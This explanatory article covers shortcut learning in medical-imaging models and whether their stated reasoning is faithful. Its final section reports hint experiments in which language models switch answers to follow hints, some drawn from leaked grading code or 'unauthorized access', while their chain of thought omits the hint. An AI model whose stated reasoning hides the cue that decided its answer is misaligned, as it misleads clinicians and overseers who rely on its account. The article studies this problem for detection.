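# Detecting shortcut learning when a model's stated reasoning cites only legitimate features

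## Shortcuts, legitimate features and stated reasoning

In shortcut learning, a machine-learning model learns to predict the right answer from a feature that accidentally correlates with that answer in its training data but is not evidence for it. The model does well on similar data but fails where the correlation no longer holds. Researchers have found shortcut learning in object recognition, language tasks and medical imaging. It is harder to notice when a model writes out reasons for its answers, because a doctor might accept every stated reason even though something else determined the answer.

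In a hypothetical case, a model looks at a chest X-ray and answers "pneumonia", citing an opacity (a whitish patch where the lung should look dark) in the right lower lobe. The X-ray also has a small marker in the corner, which this hospital's technicians place on every film. If the marker were absent and every other pixel were the same, the model would answer "no pneumonia". The hospital treats many pneumonia patients, so the marker was correlated with the disease in the training data. In 2018, Zech and colleagues examined a real pneumonia model whose training data had a similar correlation.

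### Three questions about one marker

Three questions about the marker are useful to ask separately. Is it available, meaning that it predicts the label in the data? Does the model rely on it, meaning that the output changes when only the marker changes? Does the stated reasoning, the text the model gives as its reasons, mention it? For the invented X-ray, the answers are yes, yes and no. Other combinations are possible, and a test that answers one question often leaves the other two open.

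Whether a model can state its reasoning depends on its type. Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from image classifiers, which take in an image and output only a score for each diagnosis. They are usually evaluated by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the model ranks every pair backwards. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical design, in which a vision encoder extracts features from the image and a text decoder turns those features and the user's prompt into readable text. Stated reasoning includes both the chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that many of these models write before they answer,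 and the reasons that others give afterwards.

Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, count ten open vision-language models for chest X-rays as of early 2026, alongside more than 35 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. They also note that earlier work found the chain of thought often has little to do with a model's internal computation, even though people have come to treat it as showing how the model decides.

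In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) separate whether a shortcut is available from whether a model relies on it. They gave each of five diagnoses its own symbol and stamped the symbols on training X-rays. About 81% of the images got the symbols of the diagnoses the patient had, 9% got the symbols of the diagnoses the patient did not have, and 10% got none. They trained one classifier on these images and another on unmarked images, then tested both on 234 X-rays that three radiologists had labelled.

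| Test films | Classifier trained on marked films (average AUC) | Classifier trained on clean films (average AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| No symbols | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Symbol only on films with the disease | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Symbol only on films without the disease | 0.001 | 0.865 |

An AUC of 0.001 means that nearly every film without the disease scored higher than nearly every film with it. The symbols were equally visible to both classifiers, but only one relied on them. That classifier performed slightly better than the other on ordinary films, so its performance there did not reveal the shortcut.

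These classifiers output a score without reasons, so an evaluator can test only whether they rely on a cue. When a vision-language model states its reasoning, the evaluator can also check whether it mentions the cue. This second test only makes sense once the evaluator has established that the model relied on the cue, because leaving out a cue that had no effect is not a fault. The mention rate is therefore the share of cases in which the reasoning gives the cue as a reason, counting only cases where the cue changed the answer.

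### What makes a cue a shortcut

A cue is any property of the input that a model could use to predict the label. It is harder to say which cues are bad. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. Its toy example is a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit this data, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. The network learned position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes moved.

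Benchmark designers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets. All three rules pass this kind of test, so it can't be used to distinguish them. We also can't tell from the data which rule the designer wanted, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution "is clearly in the eye of the beholder".

Later definitions replace the beholder's judgment with different criteria. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses relevance to the task. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, both in the world and in photo collections, but the background is irrelevant if the task is to classify a bird by its own characteristics. If the task is instead to classify by habitat, the background becomes the relevant part. By this definition, an irrelevant correlation becomes a shortcut only when a model uses it.

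Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, judge whether a feature is a shortcut by where the model will be used. COVID-19 causes lung opacity in any hospital, so the link between them holds at new hospitals, whereas a hospital's watermark predicts COVID-19 only among the hospitals that supplied the training films. The watermark is therefore a shortcut for a model used at new hospitals, but might not be one for a model used only at the original ones. They add that both features predict the label in the training data, so no amount of that data can show which is the shortcut, and someone has to supply causal knowledge from outside it.

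The field has not settled on one criterion. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, went through 287 papers and sorted them by what the researchers held against the correlations they called spurious. In 126 papers the complaint was that the correlation does not generalize, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it. Only 12 used the textbook statistical meaning, a correlation that is not causal. (Some papers count more than once.)

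The choice of definition hardly matters for the corner marker, because all of these complaints apply to it. A definition that works for medical models combines the two most common complaints. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not evidence for it in the sense the task intends, so it can fail elsewhere. A legitimate feature is a cue that a competent practitioner would accept as evidence for the answer. By this definition, the marker is a shortcut whether or not any model uses it, so judging that a cue is a shortcut is separate from finding that a model relies on it.

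### A chest drain and a patient's age

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, with air in the space around it. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A drain is therefore evidence of a pneumothorax that doctors have already found, but it doesn't help detect untreated cases, which are life-threatening.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, audited the mistakes of a classifier trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the missed pneumothoraces noticed that many had no chest drain, and then labelled the test films for drains. The classifier's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Four out of five pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so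 the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been diagnosed.

Newer models show the same pattern. Li and colleagues tested the vision encoders of eight large pretrained models on the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, where the visible signs are faintest. With a simple classifier on top, one encoder detected 96.7% of these cases when a tube was in the image. Without a tube, none of the eight did better than random guessing. Further training of the whole network raised that encoder's result on films without tubes to 72%. The models also outlined the pneumothorax poorly with or without a tube, which suggests they may have learned to associate the diagnosis with the tube without learning to locate the pneumothorax. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites earlier work that found a similar gap in six models trained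 to match images to text.

None of these comparisons removed the drain from a film while leaving everything else unchanged, so they don't strictly show reliance on drains. Patients with drains may differ from other patients in ways that also show on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be more accurate on films with drains, which could account for some of the gap. Still, a drop from near-perfect detection to chance is hard to explain if the drain had no effect on the predictions.

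*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that "wiring" was one of a multimodal model's top concepts when it had to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. The concept responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Like drains, these are traces of what a doctor suspected or did, and whether they are legitimate features depends on the task. A drain is excellent evidence for counting the treated patients on a ward, but it is a shortcut if the task is to detect a collapsed lung before anyone has acted.

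Age poses a different difficulty because it stays informative wherever the model is used. Many diseases become more common with age, and a doctor who ignored this would make worse diagnoses. But a model that relies on age in place of the findings can miss a disease in a patient of an unusual age for it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, treat the influence of age as a sum of effects. One effect reflects biology and may improve the predictions. Another adds little accuracy and makes the model's errors fall unevenly across age groups, and they call only this effect shortcut learning.

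Brown and colleagues also show why finding age information inside a model is not enough to establish that the model uses it. Their classifier for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) was never trained to predict age, yet a simple readout from its inner layers could estimate a patient's age with an average error of 11.9 years. The error was 13.6 years when always guessing the mean age and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. To test whether the classifier used this information, they trained 125 versions that encoded age to different degrees. Unfairness across ages rose weakly with the amount of age information, with a rank correlation of 0.22 in absolute value. In a dermatology model, where acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others and the model encoded age strongly, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. They concluded that the acne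 model was unfair for some other reason. That may be right, but the two correlations are too similar to be strong grounds for opposite conclusions.

Human readers also use background facts. Sharma and colleagues recorded radiologists and trainees reasoning aloud over chest X-rays. When the patient's history, demographics or earlier films were on file, 54.9% of the recordings referred to them. Among images where only some readers used this context, using it improved agreement with the original report for 29.4% and worsened it for 26.7%. A legitimate feature can still mislead a reader, so calling age legitimate does not settle how much weight a model should give it.

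### Plausible reasons and faithful reasons

The terms for judging stated reasoning come from work on explaining language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers had often treated the two qualities as the same.

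Plausibility and faithfulness can each occur without the other. The invented X-ray report is plausible but unfaithful, because a clinician would accept the opacity as a reason for the diagnosis, while the model actually relied on the marker. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Such a component gets very good at sounding like a person, but nothing in its training ties what it writes to the system's decision. The X-ray model's explanation would have been faithful but implausible if it had written "pneumonia, because films with this corner marker usually show pneumonia". No clinician would accept that as a reason, but it would have been true and far more useful to the hospital.

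An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes the related point that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer was correct.

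Asking doctors to rate a model's reasoning cannot establish that it is faithful, because they can only judge whether it is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. Reasoning that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with convincing reasons, and wrongly assumes the model used those reasons.

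Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of the computation, so Jacovi and Goldberg think no method will meet a strict yes-or-no standard. They ask instead how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. Researchers have not yet agreed on a scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers must rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, which can give different results.

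### False citations and idle ones

Suppose a radiologist checks the X-ray in the example. If the right lower lobe is clear, the model has made a false citation, because it named a finding that is not there. If the opacity is there, the citation is true but may still be idle, meaning that the opacity did not affect the model's answer.

A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose the model answers "pneumonia" whenever its score is above 0.5, and this film, with both marker and opacity, scores 0.62. Removing the marker lowers the score to 0.41 and flips the answer. Removing the opacity, with the marker restored, lowers the score only to 0.60, so the answer didn't depend on the opacity. If removing the opacity had instead lowered the score to 0.45, the answer would have depended on both features, and the stated reasoning would be incomplete because it cited the opacity but not the marker.

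Someone who can read the film can catch a false citation by checking it against the image. An idle citation passes that check because it describes the patient correctly. Detecting it requires changing the input and rerunning the model, or examining the model's internals. A false citation can still be faithful to how the model reached its answer. If the model mistook a rib shadow for an opacity and that decided the answer, then citing "opacity in the right lower lobe" accurately reports the basis for the answer, even though the patient has no opacity there.

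Checking a model's reasoning against the image addresses only part of the problem. Sharma and colleagues had experts compare model-written and radiologist-written reasoning without knowing which was which, and the radiologists' reasoning was much more accurate, both in its facts and in where it pointed on the film. A model could close that gap, citing only real and correctly located findings, and still base its answers on the marker in the corner.

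## How hospitals, scanners and treatments become cues for disease

A hospital's marker becomes a cue for disease only when the hospitals that supplied the data differ in how often the disease occurs and their images carry some trace of where they came from. Anything that identifies a hospital with a higher disease rate then also predicts the disease, even if it has nothing to do with the illness. If the disease rates were equal, recognizing the hospital would not help a model predict the label.

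*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates this with CAMELYON17, a collection of microscope images of tissue, some with breast-cancer metastases. Images from one hospital have a pink cast, while those from another are more purple. If one hospital mainly did preventive examinations and the other specialized in treating breast cancer, a classifier could do well by telling the two colours apart. A test set from the same two hospitals would not expose the problem, because colour would predict cancer there too.

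### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Real data can be this lopsided. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia | Share |
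|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

Zech and colleagues give two explanations for the high pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai. Most of its X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also followed a looser standard than those of the other two systems, because the software that read its reports counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Some of the difference in rates may therefore come from the labelling rather than the patients. In either case, recognizing Mount Sinai helps a model predict the label during training.

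They trained one image classifier on the NIH films, another on the Mount Sinai films and a third on both, and tested all three on films from patients left out of training. They used Indiana's films only for testing. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
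| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between a classifier's AUC at the hospitals where it was trained and its AUC elsewhere. The AUC elsewhere was significantly lower for the classifier trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai, the one trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, and the one trained at both and tested at Indiana. The other two classifiers were trained at a single hospital and tested at Indiana, and their drops could have been chance. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia films, so every result there is imprecise. For the classifier trained at both hospitals, the 95% confidence interval at Indiana ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

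The third classifier (bottom row) had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested separately on the two hospitals that make up that set. Pooling the data made the classifier look much better at detecting pneumonia than it was. It did not obviously make the classifier worse, since it still had the highest AUC of the three at Indiana.

### What the hospital's name predicts by itself

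Zech and colleagues also tested a rule that ignores the image. It gives all Mount Sinai films one score and all NIH films a lower one. The counts in the first table are enough to calculate its AUC.

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the two hospitals' 15,868 pneumonia films (0.915), and NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 films without pneumonia (0.799). The rule's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random pneumonia film above a random film without pneumonia, with ties counted as half. It ranks the pair correctly when the pneumonia film is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, which has probability 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731. The films tie when both come from the same hospital, which has probability 0.252 and adds 0.126. The total is 0.857, which is also the average of the two shares, 0.915 and 0.799. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 on their test set, where the proportions were slightly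 different.

So a rule that uses no information from the lungs has a higher AUC than either single-hospital classifier achieved on its own hospital's patients. The natural baseline for the pooled result of 0.931 is therefore 0.861, not 0.5. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (Schnorrenberg, Ernsting and colleagues, 2026) calls for a similar control in pathology, a "provenance-only baseline" that predicts the diagnosis from the sample's origin.

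The same arithmetic can show where the third classifier's advantage comes from. About three-quarters of the pairs contain one image from each hospital. To score 0.931 overall with only 0.733 and 0.805 within the individual hospitals, the classifier must have ranked roughly 98% of these mixed pairs correctly, about the same share as the rule that ignores the image.

Some of this success could be legitimate. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker in general, with 46.1% of films labeled for fluid around the lung against 11.9% at NIH, so its pneumonia films might look worse than NIH's negative films for medical reasons. The two single-hospital classifiers give an idea of how much this matters, because neither could learn that one hospital has more pneumonia than the other. By the same estimate, the Mount Sinai classifier ranked about 89% of the mixed pairs correctly and the NIH classifier about 79%.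 Training on both hospitals raised this to 98%. The third classifier most likely improved by learning to tell the hospitals apart rather than by detecting pneumonia better, because it was hardly better at Mount Sinai than the classifier trained there, and slightly worse at NIH than the one trained there.

### Recognizing the hospital from the image

This explanation requires that a model can identify the hospital from the pixels. Zech and colleagues tested this by training a separate network to identify the hospital system. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana films (95.6%).

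They then made heatmaps of the regions that contributed to the answers of the network trained to name the hospital. Some of the brightest spots fell on the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to show left and right, which is a legitimate feature for that task. Retellings of the study often misattribute these heatmaps to a pneumonia model. The heatmaps show that the token identifies the hospital, but not that the pneumonia classifiers relied on it.

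Parts of the film without the token also revealed the hospital. The heatmap method divides each film into 49 regions. Across 100 NIH films, an average of about 36 regions per film were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and in some films all 49 were. Zech and colleagues suggest that the cause could be subtle differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their images. Covering the token would therefore leave most of this evidence in place.

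### Changing the disease rates on purpose

A lower AUC at a new hospital is weak evidence of shortcut learning, because the new hospital also has different patients, equipment and labelling. Zech and colleagues therefore controlled how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with equal rates in men and women. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. The hospital-only column in the table below gives the AUC of the rule that ignores the image, calculated for each cohort in the same way as the 0.857 above.

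| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Hospital-only AUC | Classifier's AUC on the same two hospitals | Classifier's AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the classifier did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The more the rates differed, the better it did at those hospitals, but its AUC in Indiana was lower for every unequal cohort than for the equal one.

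The results in the bottom two rows are hard to explain unless the classifier uses the hospital. In the top rows, it might do well because Mount Sinai's patients look sicker, which would make pneumonia there easy to tell from a healthy film at NIH. But in the bottom rows nearly all the pneumonia is at NIH, and many of the films without pneumonia come from Mount Sinai's sicker patients. A classifier that judged only the lungs should do worse here than on the balanced cohort, yet the AUC rose from 0.739 to 0.849.

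The experiment has weaknesses. The test films had the same unequal rates as the training films, so the test changed along with the classifier. The Indiana results again depend on a few dozen pneumonia films, and the interval for the most extreme Mount Sinai cohort (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819).

The experiment also doesn't meet the strict definition of reliance, which requires changing the cue in a film and seeing whether the answer changes. Zech and colleagues instead changed the training data and compared five classifiers. Their results are good evidence that a link between hospital and disease in the training data leads classifiers to use the hospital. The results can't show whether the hospital determined the answer for a particular patient, or which of its many traces was responsible.

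### Traces of treatment and examination

A test at a new hospital can expose a model that relies on one hospital's marker, because the marker is missing there. It is much less useful for detecting reliance on cues that come from medical practice, which is similar everywhere. The standard example is the chest drain. Most hospitals use drains, so a classifier that relies on them, as the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited seemed to, could do well in repeated external tests. Zech and colleagues describe how such a classifier could miss a collapsed lung in an emergency department, where patients arrive untreated and have no drain yet.

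The equipment used for an examination can also reflect what doctors already know. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, so a model could assign a higher probability of pneumonia to any portable film. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model might generalize well but still have little clinical use. Doctors would already know that the patients it flagged were ill.

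Training a model for a single hospital doesn't guarantee that it will be free of such cues, because departments can differ too. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of the portable films from inpatient wards had a pneumonia label, compared with 32.8% from the emergency department. A network trained to tell the departments apart classified all 6,254 test films correctly. The researchers had to look through the images by hand to find out why. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency films with inverted colours, so that air looked white. Those films also had distinctive text on them.

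Photographs of skin lesions can carry similar traces. A doctor worried about a mole may put a ruler next to it or draw on the skin to mark it for surgery. If doctors do this more often for suspicious moles, rulers and ink predict melanoma in the archive. A classifier that relied on them would partly be repeating an earlier doctor's suspicion, and would lose these cues at a patient's first visit, before anyone has measured or marked the mole. Cropping can often remove rulers and ink because they usually lie beside the lesion. A chest drain is harder to remove because it runs through the part of the image that the model needs to examine.

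### Knee X-rays and beer

Some cues, unlike a drain, a ruler or a metal token, are too diffuse for anyone to point to. Hill, Koback and Schilling demonstrated this in 2024 with a deliberately absurd task. They trained models to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans (Dartmouth Health, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*). They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large arthritis research project (Medical Economics, 2024).

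The models predicted diet more accurately than they should have if knees contained no information about it. Dartmouth Health, the hospital system where the researchers work, calls the accuracy surprising. A later paper, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, calls it moderate and describes the accompanying heatmaps as spurious. A heatmap can highlight part of a knee when a model predicts diet, just as it can when a model predicts arthritis, and the highlighted region can look like a finding.

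The researchers point to differences in X-ray equipment and markers between the clinics. If people near one clinic drink more beer than people near another, a trace of the clinic predicts beer drinking just as a trace of Mount Sinai predicts pneumonia. This explanation may be incomplete, because a knee X-ray can also contain information about a patient's age, sex and weight, all of which could be correlated with diet. The models could even predict the year an X-ray was taken, which changes in equipment might explain but a patient's diet would not.

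Hill and colleagues tried to remove the cues, with little success. When they stopped a model from learning one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. A hospital could therefore cover the corner marker in its training images, retrain its model and confirm that the marker no longer affects the answer, but the new model might rely on image compression or the scanner's contrast instead. The test for the marker would not detect this.

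A good score on this task is immediately suspicious because nobody believes a kneecap can show whether someone dislikes beans. If the model had used the same cues to predict arthritis, the score would have looked like success.

### Stains and scanners in pathology

Laboratories cut, stain and scan the thin slices of tissue that pathologists examine. Each step varies between laboratories and affects the image. Many AI systems for pathology now start from a foundation model, a large network pre-trained on unlabelled tissue images. This network converts each small patch of tissue into a list of numbers called features, and developers then train a simple classifier on these features for each diagnosis. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that pre-training tends to make the network record any pattern that recurs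 in the images. The features therefore describe the laboratory's stain as well as the tissue.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PathoROB, a benchmark that measures the problem. It contains around 100,000 patches from 34 medical centers, covering 28 biological classes such as tumour and normal tissue. The researchers found weaknesses in all 20 foundation models they tested. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, the models' features identified a slide's hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy.

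The hospital being decodable does not establish that a diagnosis depends on it. PathoROB's main measure, the robustness index, goes a step further by asking which patches a model treats as similar. Take a tumour patch from hospital A and find the patches whose features are closest to it. Neighbours that are also tumours from hospital A are uninformative, because they match in both respects. The index counts only two kinds of neighbour: those with the same biology from a different hospital, and those with different biology from the same hospital. Summed over all patches, it is

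robustness index = same biology, other hospital ÷ (same biology, other hospital + other biology, same hospital).

If the 11 nearest neighbours of a tumour patch from hospital A are seven tumour patches from hospital A, three tumour patches from hospital B and one normal patch from hospital A, its counts give 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. The index counts only neighbours that share either the patch's biology or its hospital, but not both. It is 1 if they all share the biology and 0 if they all share the hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models.

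Ordinary accuracy does little to reveal a low score on the index. Grisi and colleagues calculated the index for 20 models on lymph-node tissue from two hospitals. Virchow2 scored 0.806 and Hibou-L scored 0.013. Yet a simple classifier could separate tumour from normal tissue with 98.8% accuracy using Virchow2's features and 97.1% using Hibou-L's.

The index leaves out many patches because they have no informative neighbours nearby. On the lymph-node data, it counted only 10% to 46% of patches, depending on the model, so the scores of two models can describe different sets of patches. Grisi and colleagues propose a replacement that compares distances and gives every patch a score. By this measure, even the best models had some patches for which the hospital outweighed the biology.

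Both measures describe how a model arranges its features, so neither directly tests whether a diagnosis relies on the hospital. PathoROB includes a separate test for that, similar to the pneumonia experiment with engineered disease rates. Researchers train classifiers on sets in which the link between hospital and diagnosis grows from none to complete. Every training set has the same size and the same number of cases from each hospital and each class. The test set is always balanced, which avoids a weakness of the pneumonia experiment. If a classifier ignores the hospital, its accuracy should hardly change as the link grows.

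Grisi and colleagues ran this kind of test on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals, using four foundation models that process whole slides. On average across all strengths of the link, the classifiers lost between 6.5% and 24.5% of their above-chance accuracy, depending on the model. Among the 20 models that process small patches, those with a higher robustness index tended to lose less accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.92 on three datasets. The index therefore helps predict which models will produce classifiers that rely on the hospital.

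BIFOLD describes a model that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue, and then confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025), which introduced an earlier version of the index, looked for a pattern across many errors. It used a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours, so the images that caused a mistake can be identified. This analysis covered only two cancer types, with data from five hospitals each, so about 20% of the misleading neighbours should have come from the patch's own hospital by chance. For the worst model, the figure was over 95% among the closest neighbours.

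What looks like a hospital cue may mostly be a scanner cue. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted one model's features for tissue patches from five Dutch hospitals. Patches from the three hospitals that used the same type of scanner formed a single cluster. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner, and their patches formed separate clusters. This suggests that the features mostly reflected the scanner, but separating its effect from other differences between hospitals would require scanning the same slides on several machines.

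Filiot and colleagues also showed that further training can reduce the problem. Across ten foundation models, it raised the average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87, and the five Dutch hospitals had not contributed to that training. The improvement was uneven, with one older model, Phikon, rising from 0.011 to only 0.244 on the lymph-node data. Even a higher index reflects only the differences that someone has recorded. Grisi and colleagues note that their measure needs a label for each suspected cue, so it can't detect one that nobody thought to label.

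Nearly all the models in these studies produced scores or features and wrote no reasons. Three of the 20 patch models that Grisi and colleagues tested were trained on images paired with text, but the researchers used only their image features. A vision-language model that writes pathology reports also begins with an image encoder. If that encoder captures the stain and the scanner along with the tissue, all of this information reaches the part of the model that writes the report. The usual vocabulary of these reports describes the tissue and has few words for the scanner.

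## Why stated reasoning leaves out the cue that decided the answer

To measure how often a model leaves out a cue that changed its answer, researchers need cases where they know the cue changed it. This is hard to establish when the cue is the scanner, because nobody can easily swap the scanner and keep everything else about the image the same. Researchers therefore usually add a hint to a multiple-choice question and compare the model's answers with and without it to see when the answer depends on the hint.

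### The hint experiment

The researchers first ask the question without a hint and record the model's answer. They then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option. They read the reasoning in those cases, or have another language model judge it, and count how often it gives the hint as a reason.

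Suppose a model answers 200 questions with and without hints, and 40 of its answers change to the hinted option when the hints are added. If its reasoning cites the hint as a reason in 10 of those 40 cases, the mention rate is 25%. A few of the 40 answers might have changed anyway, since models often answer differently when asked twice. Researchers can estimate how many by counting how often answers change to options that no hint pointed to.

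Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version they suggested an answer, and in another they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option always came first. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), these cues systematically shifted the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the chain of thought did not mention the cues.

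In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the experiment with two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used six kinds of hint:

- the user's own opinion
- an earlier answer attributed to the model
- a black square next to the right option in every worked example
- invented metadata containing the answer
- leaked grading code
- a message telling the model it had gained unauthorized access to the answer

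On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used the hint, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. They also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions.

Of these hints, the black square most resembles a hospital's marker on an X-ray. Nothing in the prompt explains the square, so the model can learn only from the examples that it accompanies the right answer. Most of the other hints state the answer in words, which a hospital's marker never does. Such hints should be easier for a model to report than most shortcuts in medical images, so a low mention rate for them suggests that models will rarely mention those shortcuts either.

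### Hints that point to the right answer

In its 2025 reports on new models, Anthropic stated that the models no longer followed hints often enough for the experiment to be useful. A 2026 replication found that this was a mistake. It covered ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six reasoning models with downloadable weights. A human designed nearly all of the experiments, and an automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, carried out the replication.

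All thirty models still changed some of their answers to match a hint. The newer Claude models followed wrong hints less often than the older ones, but often enough to study. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, followed the black square on 24% of the questions where the square pointed to a wrong answer.

The replication also compared hints that pointed to the correct answer with hints that pointed to a wrong one. Every model mentioned correct hints less often, with a median gap of 34 percentage points.

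Part of this gap arises because the experiment also counts answers that would have become right without the hint. A correct hint can only change the answer to a question the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without help. Suppose a model first got 100 questions wrong. With a correct hint, it gets 30 of them right, but it would have gotten 15 of those right anyway. If its reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of the 15 cases where the hint made the difference, and in none of the other 15, the true mention rate is 80%, but the measured rate would be 12 out of 30, or 40%.

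To correct for this, the replication ran each of these questions five times without a hint and dropped any that the model got right at least once. This removed about 41% of them and reduced the median gap to 19 points, but the gap remained in all thirty models. In a separate check, the replication counted any reference to the hint as a mention, even if the reasoning did not treat the hint as a reason, and the median gap was about 21 points.

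Few questions could be used to test correct hints, because these models answer most of the questions correctly without a hint. On one of the two question sets, most Claude models had only 14 to 63 usable questions. That is too few to rank the models against each other, but thirty gaps in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

An earlier experiment on DeepSeek R1 found a much larger difference. Young reports that when Cornish and Rogers gave the model 445 logic puzzles, it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

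This matters for medical shortcuts because a shortcut usually points to the correct answer in the data the model learned it from. In Palepu and Beam's training X-rays, the symbols matched the patient's diagnoses nine times as often as they contradicted them. A hospital that checks a model by reading its reasoning on ordinary cases will mostly see X-rays where the shortcut and the disease agree. If models behave with shortcuts as they do with hints, their reasoning is least likely to mention the shortcut in these cases.

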